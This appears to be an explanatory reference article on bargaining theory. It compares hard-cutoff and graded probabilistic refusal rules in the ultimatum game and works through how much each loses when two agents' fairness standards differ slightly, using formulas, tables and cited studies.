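# Graded and threshold refusal rules for agents with slightly different standards of fairness

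## Why does a small disagreement about fairness matter?

In game theory, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two agents can both gain by agreeing, but different agreements favour different sides. Examples include a buyer and a seller negotiating a price, or two states negotiating a treaty. The total gain from agreeing is called the surplus, or "the pie". Each agent usually has a fairness standard, which is its idea of a fair division of the pie, and the two standards may differ. A refusal rule is an agent's policy for turning down divisions it regards as unfair. It is easy to design a rule for dealing with a partner who demands nearly everything, but much harder to design one for a partner who means well and whose standard differs from the agent's own by a percentage point or two.

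### The ultimatum game

The simplest setting for the problem is the ultimatum game. One agent, the proposer, makes one final offer of how to divide $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, both get what the proposer suggested, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

The disagreement point is what each side gets without an agreement. Here it is zero for both, but it can be something else. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Housman (2025) gives pairs of people four minutes to split $10 and a bag of chocolate. If the talks fail, one of them gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Leaving the chocolate aside, the surplus is $6, because $4 of the money is there whether or not they agree. The two can honestly disagree about what is fair, because halving the cash gives each person $5, while halving the surplus gives $7 to the person with the $4 fallback and $3 to the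 other.

The standard analysis of the ultimatum game works backwards from the responder's choice. If the proposer offers a penny out of $10, a responder that cares only about money accepts, because the alternative is nothing. The same reasoning holds for any other positive offer, so a proposer that foresees this offers a penny. *Sequential games*, a chapter on behavioural economics, analyses a version in whole dollars and finds two solutions. In one, the proposer offers $1 and the responder accepts, though it would have refused $0. In the other, the proposer offers $0 and the responder accepts, since it would get nothing either way.

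An even split can also be a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. If the responder plans to refuse anything under $5 and the proposer plans to offer $5, a lower offer would earn the proposer nothing, and a laxer plan would earn the responder the same $5. The same is true if the responder refuses anything under $9 and the proposer offers $9, and practically every other division of the money can be an equilibrium too. Game theorists rule out most of these with a stricter requirement, subgame perfection, under which the strategies must form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches when the agents follow their plans. A responder who was offered $3 would do better to accept it than to refuse as planned, so the plan doesn't meet this requirement, and only offers of next to nothing remain.

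As an account of one isolated decision this is hard to fault. It is a poor guide to what sort of agent to be, or to build. A proposer who can predict that the responder accepts anything will offer it a penny, every time, and the responder's readiness to make the best of each offer is the reason the offers are so bad. A responder who predictably refuses anything under $5 gets $5. (This assumes that the proposer sees the policy coming and adjusts to it, which not every proposer will.)

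Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, makes the point with a longer game. Two agents who can read each other's source code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If they cooperate throughout, each scores 12, and if they never cooperate, each scores 8. Suppose one agent will cooperate in only three rounds and insists that the other cooperate in all four, which would give the first agent 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky argues that the second agent should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise every agent who can read its code will offer it this bargain and never the even one. An agent is exploitable, in this sense, if it will accept less than its fair share while the other side gets more than its own.

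### Two rules for refusing

So the responder needs a policy for which offers to refuse. The pie has size 1, x is the share the proposer keeps, and f is the share the responder thinks is fair for the proposer to keep. The responder considers an offer unfair when x is greater than f.

A threshold rule, or hard cutoff, accepts every offer at or above a fixed line and refuses every offer below it. The responder would most obviously set the line at its own fair share, 1 − f, but could set it lower. A graded rule accepts every fair offer and refuses unfair ones with a probability that rises with their unfairness, so it usually accepts slightly unfair offers and seldom accepts grossly unfair ones. The probability of refusal has to rise fast enough that a proposer gains nothing on average by asking for more. In some versions, the responder instead accepts the unfair offer and imposes a penalty on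 the proposer that rises with the unfairness.

Suppose two laboratories can rent a machine for 100 hours only if they pool their money. One proposes to keep 52 hours and give the other 48, which it sincerely believes is fair. The responder sincerely believes a 50:50 split is fair. Here x is 0.52, f is 0.50, and the gap between their standards is 0.02.

Under a threshold rule that rejects any offer below 50 hours, the responder refuses the offer of 48. The proposer loses 52 hours and the responder loses 48, although the offer was only two hours short and neither of them cheated or bluffed. Under a graded rule, the responder would most likely accept, with a small chance that the deal falls through.

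The responder could keep the hard cutoff but lower it to 45 hours, so that the honest offer of 48 passes. But a proposer who learns the cutoff can then offer 45 and keep 55 without risk, and an honest proposer who thinks 56:44 is fair still gets nothing, because the responder rejects an offer of 44. Any hard cutoff lets a proposer who knows it offer the minimum safely, and loses every deal in which the honest offer falls below it.

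### Where a low offer comes from

The responder could easily decide if it knew why the offer was low, but an offer of 48 hours can have at least three causes.

An offer of 48 hours out of 100 can come from an honest difference in standards, as in the example. It can also come from a mistake. The proposer may agree that 50:50 is fair but believe the machine has only 96 free hours, so it offers 48, meaning to give half, and takes the rest. Or it may have the hours right but misjudge the responder, perhaps because its last few partners all thought 48 was a fair share. The offer can also be an attempt to exploit the responder. In that case, the proposer knows there are 100 hours and thinks an even split is fair, but asks for 52 because it expects to get them.

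These three cases call for different responses. Refusing is right against an exploiter because it takes away the profit. If the other side has miscounted, refusing wastes far more than necessary, since one sentence would correct the mistake. If the two sides sincerely hold different standards of fairness, refusing leaves both with nothing and may well not change the other's opinion.

All three proposers, however, have made the same offer. The responder can ask for reasons, but the exploiter will give the same ones as the honest proposer. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, a thesis on learning agents in social dilemmas, points out that agents in adversarial settings have an incentive to conceal private information. The responder can also err because, as the thesis explains, judging how cooperative an opponent is requires estimating how likely a cooperative opponent would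 have been to act as this one did. An agent that poorly understands the situation, or how its opponent sees it, can mistake cooperation for defection or the reverse.

The responder also cannot settle the matter by being generous to anyone who claims a different standard. Yudkowsky objects that this gives everyone else a reason to skew their definitions of fairness. They may do so unconsciously, since a proposer may sincerely hold a convenient standard after finding the arguments for it easier to believe.

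The choice of rule is hard because the responder must commit to one answer for an offer of 48 hours, and that answer will apply to honest and dishonest proposers alike.

### Why honest standards differ

There are good reasons to expect sincere and competent agents to consider different divisions fair, so a shortfall is not necessarily a sign of error or bad faith.

Part of the difficulty is measurement. Agents seldom care about money or hours for their own sake, so theorists use utility, a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. Multiplying all of one agent's utilities by a hundred changes none of its choices. "Give both sides the same utility" therefore means nothing until someone picks the scales, and the agents' preferences don't determine which scales to pick.

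Bargaining theorists have looked for principles that give the same answer on any scale. The lecture notes *Bargaining Solutions* (2026) present two popular candidates for a fair division. John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed that each side get the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both solutions treat identical sides the same and don't depend on the choice of scale, and under both, neither side could gain more without the other gaining less. But Nash also required that deleting an unchosen option leave the answer unchanged, while Kalai and Smorodinsky instead required that an agent never do worse because its options have improved.

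In the laboratory example, the proposer could use all 100 hours, but the responder has only enough samples for 92. Every hour a laboratory can use is worth the same to it.

- Nash's solution maximises the product of the two gains. With 100 hours to share, the product is largest at 50 × 50 = 2,500. Nobody was going to give the responder more than 92 hours, so the limit on its samples changes nothing, and the answer is 50:50.
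- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution compares the most that each could gain, which is 100 hours for the proposer and 92 for the responder, and divides the hours in that ratio. The proposer gets 100 × 100/192, or about 52.1 hours, and the responder about 47.9.

Rounded to whole hours, that is the disagreement over 52:48. Each laboratory has correctly applied a textbook solution to the same facts. The gap between the two solutions grows with the asymmetry. If the responder had samples for only 60 hours, Nash's solution would still give 50:50, while the other solution would give 62.5:37.5.

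Reasonable measures of joint welfare can recommend different outcomes when two agents' positions are not interchangeable. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) show in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that if the positions are interchangeable, and the agents can toss a fair coin that both of them see, every impartial measure recommends the same outcome. In one of their asymmetric games, the agents get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option pays them 4 and 1, and the other pays 2 each. The first gives the largest total, and the second is best for the worse-off agent. Tossing a coin between the two options, which pays the agents 3 and 1.5 on average, maximises Nash's product. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between agents built on such different principles "normative disagreement". One of their examples is two companies that separately train AI systems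 to negotiate for them and then deploy the systems without having agreed on a principle.

A shared history might make standards converge, but it could as easily make the standards of two communities diverge. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, studies economies in which an agent can break the social norm by imposing a different outcome, at a cost to itself, and asks which divisions a society could most easily sustain as a norm everybody wants to follow. Depending on the assumptions about technology, the answer is Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money, or something else. Two agents who each learned the sensible norm of their own community could therefore meet and find each other's offers slightly insulting.

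More information does not necessarily resolve the disagreement. Baumann notes that even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent, one agent may regard an outcome as exploitation while the other regards it as fair. The laboratories could show each other their full accounts and still disagree by two hours about what is fair.

Neither a threshold rule nor a graded rule resolves a disagreement of this kind, because both start from a standard the agent already has. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asks what an agent should do once it has one. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalizes the same proposal, starts by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. In the notation above, f is an input to both rules, so a responder who thought the proposer's fair share was 0.1 could apply either rule as easily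 as one who thought it was 0.5.

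## How does a graded rule set the chance of refusal?

A responder with a fairness standard still needs a probability of refusing each unfair offer. The requirement that the proposer gain nothing on average by demanding more than a fair share almost completely determines these probabilities, so the responder can calculate them from the proposer's payoffs.

### The acceptance formula

Suppose the proposer demands x, which is more than f, and the responder accepts with probability p. The proposer gets x if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, so its expected payoff is px. It could have had f for certain by demanding f. The responder therefore cancels the whole gain from overdemanding by setting p = f/x, which makes px equal to f.

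At exactly f/x, the proposer expects the same amount whatever it demands. To turn overdemanding into a loss, the responder has to refuse slightly more often. Let the margin, m, be the amount by which the proposer's expected share falls below f for each unit it demands above f. Then px = f − m(x − f), and so, for any x greater than f,

p(x) = [f − m(x − f)] / x

The responder refuses outright wherever the formula would give a negative number.

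Suppose two players are splitting $10 and the responder thinks 5:5 is fair. If the proposer demands a 6:4 split and the margin m is 0, the responder accepts with probability 5/6. The proposer then expects 5/6 of $6, which is $5, and the responder expects 5/6 of $4, or about $3.33. Any positive margin brings the probability to just under 5/6. The table compares margins of 0 and 0.1.

| Split (proposer:responder) | Chance of acceptance, m = 0 | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Chance of acceptance, m = 0.1 | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
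|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 6:4 | 5/6 (83.3%) | $5.00 | $3.33 | 81.7% | $4.90 | $3.27 |
| 7:3 | 5/7 (71.4%) | $5.00 | $2.14 | 68.6% | $4.80 | $2.06 |
| 9:1 | 5/9 (55.6%) | $5.00 | $0.56 | 51.1% | $4.60 | $0.51 |

The responder accepts a 9:1 split more than half the time, and it would accept the laboratories' honest 52:48 offer about 25 times in 26. The responder loses much more than the proposer from an unfair offer. At 9:1, the responder's expected share drops by nearly 90%, while the proposer's drops by 8% or not at all. The responder still does better than under a hard cutoff at $5, where it would get nothing.

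A large margin produces a much harsher rule. When f is one half and m is 1, the formula becomes (1 − x)/x, and the proposer's expected payoff equals the amount it offered the responder. The responder then accepts a 9:1 split only one time in nine.

### Where the rule comes from

Yudkowsky set out the rule in a serial novel that draws on dath ilan, an invented society whose children learn bargaining theory by playing games for sweets. *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a blog post, retells the passage with $10 in place of the original 12 units. The children learn to accept a 6:4 split with slightly less than 5/6 probability, and a 7:3 split with a probability slightly further below 5/7. Their teachers insist that this is not retaliation, since a low offer could be an honest mistake. The stated aim is to give neither side a reason to distort its estimate of what is fair. The responder refuses often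 enough to cancel what the proposer stood to gain, and so refuses larger demands more often because the proposer stood to gain more from them.

The idea of using probability is older than the novel. A commenter suggested it on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, as an alternative to the post's scheme, in which two agents settle on an outcome that each considers worse for the other than a fair one. Suppose that in the post's four-round game, one agent insists on 13 for itself and 11 for the other, instead of the fair 12 each. The other agent can accept with probability 80% and otherwise let both fall back to 8. The insistent agent then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair split, and the other agent expects 10.4.

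Another reader objected that this is still exploitable, because the first agent does worse than under the fair outcome and the other does not. The commenter replied that the insistent agent gains nothing by insisting, and that the probability could be set so that it gets a little less. The margin m does this, which matters because some agents might break ties spitefully. A different commenter in the discussion used the word "pirate" for an agent that, among outcomes equally good for itself, picks the one that is worst for the other side. With m at 0, a pirate would demand the whole pie. Even a tiny penalty is enough to prevent this, provided that the pirate calculates its payoffs correctly.

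*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a formula for the idea. The responder accepts with probability (f/x) raised to the power 1.01, where f is the proposer's fair share and x is the share it demands. The proposer's expected gain therefore "slopes gently downward" as its demands rise. If the proposer demands a 6:4 split where 5:5 is fair, the responder accepts with a probability of about 83%. The penalty is very slight, since a proposer who demands $9 expects about $4.97 instead of $5, which corresponds to a margin of less than 0.01. Yudkowsky presents the rule as an informal suggestion and adds that nobody had derived it from more basic principles of decision theory.

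The 2013 post asked whether its idea was already in the literature and mentioned that somebody had suggested Schelling, without giving a chapter. Chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict* contains at least the probability. Schelling (1980) considers someone whose only available threat is a horrendous act, and who scales it down by committing to carry it out with probability r. The target gets 0 if it complies. If it defies the threat, it gains 1 when the threatener relents and loses X when the threatener follows through. Its expected payoff from defiance is therefore (1 − r) − rX, which is negative only if r is greater than 1/(1 + X).

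An unfair demand in the ultimatum game has the same structure. A proposer who asks for $6 when it could safely have had $5 stands to gain $1 or lose $5, so X is 5. The smallest chance of refusal that deters it is 1/6, which leaves a 5/6 chance of acceptance. In general, a proposer who asks for x when it could safely have had f stands to gain x − f or lose f, so the smallest chance of refusal that deters it is (x − f)/x, or 1 − f/x.

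Schelling also points out that r could be the size of a penalty instead of its probability. Threatening a certain fine of half the amount is much the same as threatening a 50% chance of the full fine. A responder could likewise accept the 6:4 split and then destroy a sixth of what each side receives. A random refusal always reduces both sides' expected gains in the same proportion, but a direct penalty need not. A responder would therefore do better to use a direct penalty if it loses little by imposing it.

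### How large should the margin be?

A proposer that knows the rule and maximises its own payoff will offer $5 under either a hard cutoff at $5 or a graded rule. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised this objection, and added that a random rule may encourage over-optimistic proposers to make unfair offers and hope to get lucky. The case for grading depends on proposers who make unfair offers despite the rule.

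Schelling makes that case with a calculation. Suppose the threat fails with probability P, whatever the chance r that the threatener would then carry it out. The threatener may have misjudged the other side's preferences or failed to get the message across, or the other side may already have committed itself. If the threatener gains 1 from success and loses Y by carrying out the threat, its expected gain is 1 − P − PrY. This falls as r rises, so the best threat is the smallest one that works. A threat fails in this way against a proposer who sincerely believes that 52:48 is fair, because no chance of refusal will persuade it that it was trying to cheat.

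The calculation assumes that every target is either fully deterrable at the minimum or not deterrable at all. Schelling compares this to dividing burglars into those who steal for money and those who steal for fun. If burglars differ by degrees, a higher chance of prison deters more of them. Similarly, some proposers would be deterred by a larger loss but not by a small one.

The other responders also matter, since a proposer often cannot tell responders apart. Yudkowsky imagines a population in which most responders accept a 7:3 split with probability 70%, giving the proposer an expected $4.90, while a few "doves" accept it with probability 90%, giving an expected $6.30. If more than 1 in 14 responders is a dove, the proposer does better by demanding $7 from everyone than by offering 5:5. The 70% corresponds to a margin of 0.05. If the ordinary responders used a margin of 0.1 instead, the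 share of doves would have to exceed 2 in 15, and with a margin of 0.5 it would have to exceed 10 in 23.

People may also fail to notice a small margin. In *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had 634 students play 200 rounds as proposers against a computer. In each round, the students divided 200 points and could offer 50, 100, 150 or 200, which the computer accepted with fixed probabilities of 44%, 55%, 70% and 100%. Offering 50 earned the most, an average of 66 points a round against 55 for the next best offer. Students who had to discover the probabilities offered an average of 90.8 points. Those who saw the probabilities on the screen in every round offered an average of 74.4, and still offered an average of 72.3 over the last 50 rounds.

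Telling the proposers how the chance of refusal depended on their offer moved them toward the most profitable offer, but they stayed well short of it, even though the second-best option reduced their expected earnings by a sixth. In Yudkowsky's formula, demanding $9 instead of $5 reduces expected earnings by about 0.6%. A software agent that computes expected values exactly would respond to that difference, but there is little reason to think students would.

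Their errors would not all hurt the responder, however. Qi and colleagues found that the more seriously risk-averse students made higher offers, and a risk-averse proposer will prefer a certain $5 to a 5/6 chance of $6 even when m is 0. About one student in ten was risk-seeking on a standard test, and a proposer of that sort may enjoy the gamble enough to take it. A responder who expects to meet such people needs a margin large enough to outweigh their taste for risk. (If x and f measured utility instead of dollars, the formula would already allow for this, but the responder would need to know the proposer's utilities.)

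### Graded rules as random thresholds

A responder can follow a graded rule by drawing a random threshold before it sees the offer, then accepting any demand up to that threshold and refusing any demand above it. The threshold is the most it will let the proposer keep this time. Let p(x) be the chance that the graded rule accepts a demand of x. If the chance that the threshold is at or above x equals p(x) for every x, the proposer faces exactly the same odds as when the responder decides at random on each offer. This works for any graded rule under which a better offer never lowers the chance of acceptance.

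A proposer who meets a graded responder is therefore in the same position as one who meets a stranger from a population of agents with different thresholds. When f is one half, m is 0 and offers are in whole dollars, the matching population of 1,000 contains 167 agents whose minimum is $5, 119 whose minimum is $4, 89 whose minimum is $3, 69 whose minimum is $2 and 56 whose minimum is $1. The remaining 500 would accept even an offer of $0.

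Letting half the population accept any offer is safe only because the proposer doesn't know which responders will do so. If it could identify those 500, it would offer each of them $0. For the same reason, a single responder that randomly draws its threshold in advance must keep the result secret until the offer is made, although the distribution it draws from should be public.

The equivalence also limits what we can learn from refusal rates. Suppose an experiment asks each person about one offer and finds that 80% accept $4 and 50% accept $3. Each person may be following a graded rule, or each may have their own hard cutoff. To find out, the experimenter would have to make the same person the same offer several times. Similarly, a proposer who deals with one partner repeatedly can find a fixed cutoff by lowering its offers until one is refused, but this won't work if the partner draws a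 new cutoff each time.

### What the rule needs in practice

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer, an employee of a financial technology company, tried a version at work. Before a year-end performance review, the employee told the boss how the chance of resigning would depend on the rating. It would be zero after the highest available rating, 10% after an average one, 30% after a below-average one, and 50% if the employee was put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the employee rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

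The probabilities could influence the boss's decision only because the boss knew the curve before choosing the rating. Whether they were large enough to deter an average rating depends on amounts that the post doesn't give. Suppose the company would gain V from keeping the employee at the top rating, and could save s in pay by giving an average rating, with a 10% risk of losing the employee. It then expects 0.9(V + s) from the average rating, which is less than V only if s is less than V/9. If V is $45,000, the risk would deter the company from giving the average rating to save any amount below $5,000.

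The curve was flawed as a fairness rule because it did not depend on how well the employee had worked. The employee wanted an accurate rating, but even an accurate rating of "average" carried a 10% chance of resignation.

The boss did not see the die, because the employee did not want a low roll to give the company early notice of a job hunt. Once the offer has arrived, though, the responder nearly always gains by accepting it, and a responder with a private die can report a lucky roll every time. A proposer who suspects this will treat the curve as a bluff. The employee offered to fix the problem by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of a secret number, in advance. The employee would reveal the number afterwards, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint and produced the reported roll. (The boss would need to contribute a number too, or the employee could choose a secret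 number that gave the desired roll.) The boss thought the hash unnecessary. One reader warned that in a workplace less used to quantified risk, the exercise could permanently damage trust.

The responder also has to count what the proposer gets after a refusal. Suppose the responder thinks that $5 is a fair total for the proposer, who could get $3 elsewhere. If the responder accepts a 6:4 split with probability 5/6, the proposer expects $5 from the acceptances and another 50 cents from its fallback, and overdemanding pays. Where the proposer's fallback is d, the formula becomes

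p(x) = [f − d − m(x − f)] / (x − d)

In the example this gives 2/3 when m is 0. It also gives the 80% in the commenter's bargain, where failure paid 8. If the proposer has spent $2 on preparations, say, a refusal leaves it worse off than if it had never made an offer, so d is −2 and the responder can accept 7 times in 8.

A second attempt is also a kind of fallback. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives the example of a buyer of paperclips who is allowed only half as many at an unfairly low price. The restriction does nothing if the buyer can get the same deal again next door. Suppose instead that a single responder applies the formula afresh to each offer, with m at 0, and the proposer starts at 9:1 and concedes a dollar after every refusal. They always reach a deal by 5:5, but on average the proposer gets about $8.33 and the responder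 only $1.67.

Even if the responder refuses to consider a second unfair offer, the proposer can still gain by opening with 9:1, which succeeds 5/9 of the time, and offering 5:5 if it fails, for an expected $7.22. Under the adjusted formula, a proposer who can always return with a fair offer at no cost has a fallback of f. The responder must therefore refuse every unfair offer until the last one, which makes the graded rule a hard cutoff. If coming back costs the proposer $1, the responder can accept a 6:4 split half the time.

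Retries can also favour the responder. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game*, simulated responders who accept with some probability and proposers who can offer again after a refusal, and found that the repetition helped the responders. The calculation above applies to a responder who never adjusts its curve to the retries.

### Curves that demand more than a fair share

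The formula allows a responder to set f at 0.1. The responder would then always accept a $9 offer but accept a 5:5 split only one time in five, and a proposer who took this curve as given could expect no more than $1 from any offer. With even a small margin, the proposer's best choice would be to offer $9.

Random threats can be very effective for this kind of extraction. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models an aggressor who demands payments by threatening a war that would hurt both sides, but who cannot commit to fighting. The aggressor may get nothing if it can only choose between war and peace, but may be able to extract the victim's entire surplus if it can take visible steps that each carry a small risk of war. Being able to make a threat probabilistic therefore helps whoever makes the threat, whether or not the demand is fair.

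A greedy curve fails when the proposer reasons in the same way as the responder. A proposer that considers 5:5 fair can keep offering it. With m at 0, the greedy responder accepts that offer one time in five, so each side expects $1. The proposer loses nothing, since $1 was the most it could expect from any offer. With m at 0.1, it gives up 40 cents. In both cases the responder expects $1 or less, when it could have had a certain $5 by accepting.

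Yudkowsky suggests that a proposer facing a responder who refuses anything under $9 should offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then expects $4.50, which is less than the $5 it would have got by accepting an even split. The proposer could offer $9 with any probability below 5/9 and still leave the responder worse off than with an even split. This is the same graded rule, used by the proposer instead of the responder. It assumes that the proposer has not already resigned itself to giving in.

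Readers of *Probabilistic Negotiation* discussed a different greedy curve, on which the responder accepts with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. This curve fails even against a proposer who gives in completely. The proposer's best reply is to offer two thirds of the $10, which the responder accepts only four times in nine. The responder expects about $2.96 and the proposer about $1.48.

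Yudkowsky would resist the demand for $9 even from a simple robot that can't reconsider, as long as somebody probably designed it that way. If proposers gave in to such robots, any agent able to rewrite itself would have a reason to become one. But a farmer should accept an "unfair" amount of grain from a field, because nobody designed the field to extract a concession.

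## How much does each rule lose when standards differ slightly?

The threshold rule and the graded rule both stop a well-informed cheat, but they lose different amounts when the proposer is honest or is unsure what the responder considers fair. The figures below are this reference's own calculations from the acceptance formula, p(x) = [f − m(x − f)]/x, with f = 0.5. Unless stated otherwise, a threshold responder sets its threshold exactly at its fair share, f, so it accepts any demand up to f and rejects anything higher.

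### A proposer who sincerely disagrees

The first case is a proposer who demands what it thinks fair and doesn't adjust to the responder's rule. If its standard gives it 0.52 of the pie, it demands 0.52. A responder with a threshold rule and a standard of 0.5 refuses, and would also refuse a demand of 0.5001, so the pair lose the whole pie whenever the proposer demands even slightly more than the responder thinks fair.

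Under a graded rule, the chance of losing the pie is 1 − p(x). Substituting the formula for p(x) gives

1 − p(x) = (1 + m)(x − f)/x

This loss goes to zero as the gap between the agents' standards goes to zero. When f is one half, the loss is roughly twice the gap if m is 0 and roughly four times the gap if m is 1.

| Proposer demands | Gap | Chance of agreement, threshold | Graded, m = 0 | Graded, m = 0.1 | Graded, m = 1 |
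|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.02 | 0 | 96.2% | 95.8% | 92.3% |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 | 90.9% | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 66.7% |

Under a graded rule with m at 0, the two laboratories that disagree over 52:48 expect to use 96.2 of the 100 hours, with 50 going to the proposer and 46.2 to the responder. The responder would have had 48 by simply accepting, so it gives up about 1.8 hours, on average, to ensure that nobody profits from offering it less than it considers fair. With m at 1, it expects 44.3 hours and loses 3.7. With a hard cutoff, it loses all 48.

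Honest proposers will sometimes be more generous than the responder requires, so a fairer test of the threshold rule averages over gaps in both directions. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be anything between −d and d, where a negative gap means the proposer wants less for itself than the responder would have allowed. Half the time the gap is negative and both rules produce a deal. The other half of the time, a responder with a hard cutoff always refuses, so the threshold rule loses half the surplus on average, whether d is 0.1 or 0.001. Under this rule, two agents gain nothing by bringing their standards closer together until the standards match exactly.

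For the graded rule with m at 0, the loss at a positive gap g is g/(0.5 + g), or about 2g. Positive gaps average d/2, so the average loss when the gap is positive is about d, and over all gaps it is about d/2. A margin of m multiplies this by 1 + m. The exact average is

(1 + m)[d − f ln(1 + d/f)] / 2d

which comes to slightly less than the approximation.

| Largest gap, d | Surplus lost, threshold | Graded, m = 0 | Graded, m = 1 |
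|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 4.4% | 8.8% |

The 50% figure somewhat overstates the loss from hard cutoffs, because real standards cluster on round numbers. If both agents in four out of five pairs think an even split is fair, and only the fifth pair has a gap drawn from the range, the threshold rule loses 10% of the surplus. But in the same case, with d at 0.05 and m at 0, the graded rule loses less than 0.5%.

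The same arithmetic covers honest mistakes, since the responder cannot tell a miscount from a sincere difference in standards.

### A calculating proposer who is unsure of the line

A self-interested proposer adjusts to the responder's rule. If it knows the responder's standard f exactly, it demands f under either rule (provided that m is above 0), the responder accepts, and nothing is lost. Now suppose the proposer knows the rule but not f, and thinks f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d.

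Against a threshold rule, a demand of x inside that range succeeds if f turns out to be at least x, which has probability (0.5 + d − x)/2d. The proposer's expected payoff is therefore

x(0.5 + d − x)/2d

The slope of this expression is (0.5 + d − 2x)/2d. At the bottom of the range, where x is 0.5 − d, the numerator is 3d − 0.5, and it falls as x rises. If d is at most 1/6, the slope is therefore never positive, so the proposer's best demand is 0.5 − d. The responder always accepts this demand, and the pair lose nothing.

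With d at 0.05, the proposer can get 0.45 for certain. Asking for 0.46 would lower the chance of acceptance to 0.9, for an expected payoff of 0.414. Asking for 0.50 would lower the expected payoff to 0.25. Because a refusal would leave it with nothing, the proposer asks for only 0.45. The responder gets 0.55, which is at least its fair share for every f in the range.

This holds only when the uncertainty is small. If d is above 1/6, the best demand is 0.25 + d/2, and some deals fail. Language models can differ by that much. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that the average offers of six models ranged from 7.5% to 67.9% of the pie. A proposer facing a comparable spread of standards around one half, with d at 0.3, would demand 0.4 and lose a third of its deals.

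Against a graded rule, a proposer that demands x gets x if x is at or below f. If x is above f, the responder sets its chance of refusal so that the proposer's expected payoff is f − m(x − f).

- If f is above x, the responder will accept the higher demand too, and the proposer gains the whole increase.
- If f is below x, the responder refuses a little more often, and the proposer's expected payoff falls by m times the increase.

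Let G be the probability, in the proposer's own estimation, that f is below x. Raising the demand pays as long as 1 − G is greater than mG. The proposer stops where the two are equal, which is where

G = 1/(1 + m)

The best demand is thus the point of the proposer's belief about f below which a fraction 1/(1 + m) lies. This holds for any smooth belief, not only a uniform one, provided that the belief is narrow enough for the acceptance formula to stay above zero. (A baker who must decide how many loaves to make before knowing how many customers will come solves the same problem, weighing the profit on one more loaf against the cost of throwing it away.)

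The proposer therefore demands the 99th percentile of its belief when the margin m is 0.01, and about the 91st when m is 0.1. When m is 1, it demands the median, because the potential gain and loss from asking for slightly more are equal. A calculating proposer errs on the side of generosity only when m is above 1.

For the uniform belief, the best demand is x = 0.5 − d + 2d/(1 + m). Averaging the chance of refusal over the values of f below x gives an expected loss of d/[(1 + m)x]. The table shows the results when d is 0.05.

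| Rule | Proposer's best demand | Surplus lost | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded, m just above 0 | 0.550 | 9.1% | 0.500 | 0.409 |
| Graded, m = 0.1 | 0.541 | 8.4% | 0.495 | 0.421 |
| Graded, m = 0.5 | 0.517 | 6.5% | 0.483 | 0.452 |
| Graded, m = 1 | 0.500 | 5.0% | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Graded, m = 3 | 0.475 | 2.6% | 0.463 | 0.511 |
| Threshold | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |

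Here the rules rank in the reverse of their order with sincere proposers. The gentlest graded rule loses the most surplus and gives the responder the least, while the hard cutoff loses nothing and gives the responder the most. As m rises, the graded rule approaches the cutoff. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* objected that a graded rule gets no better offers from a rational proposer. In fact it gets worse ones, because a proposer who is unsure which offers will be refused will offer less.

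People's offers won't match the predicted percentile exactly. Qi and colleagues had students make ultimatum game offers with known odds of acceptance, and also guess ten times at a number that they knew had a 70% chance of being 1 and was otherwise 0. The best strategy is to guess 1 every time, but only 48% of the students did so, and the others made higher offers. That sort of confusion helps the responder. A software agent that maximises its expected payoff would be less confused and, under a graded rule with a small margin, worse for the responder.

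### Why very small margins are dangerous

With m at 0, a proposer who demands 0.9, as in the earlier 9:1 split, loses nothing on average, while the responder's expected share drops from 0.5 to about 0.056. Since the proposer gains nothing on average by demanding less, the responder is relying on the goodwill of an agent it doesn't trust.

Raising the margin m slightly does little to even out the proposer's and responder's losses. With m at 0.01, the proposer loses 0.004 by demanding 0.9, and the responder loses 0.445. With m at 0.1, the proposer loses 0.04 and the responder 0.449. The losses become comparable only when m is around 1, where the proposer loses 0.4 and the responder 0.489. Under a hard cutoff, each would lose 0.5.

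This would matter little if every proposer knew f and calculated perfectly. But proposers may, like those facing Yudkowsky's doves, hope to meet an unusually generous responder, and even a small chance of meeting one can make a higher demand worthwhile. Suppose a proposer thinks there is a 98% chance that the responder's f is 0.5 and a 2% chance that it is 0.9. Demanding 0.9 instead of 0.5 gains 0.4 in the unlikely case and loses 0.4m in the likely one. With m at 0.01, the expected gain is 0.008 and the expected loss is about 0.004, so the proposer demands 0.9. A responder whose f is 0.5 then sees its expected share fall from 0.5 to 0.055.

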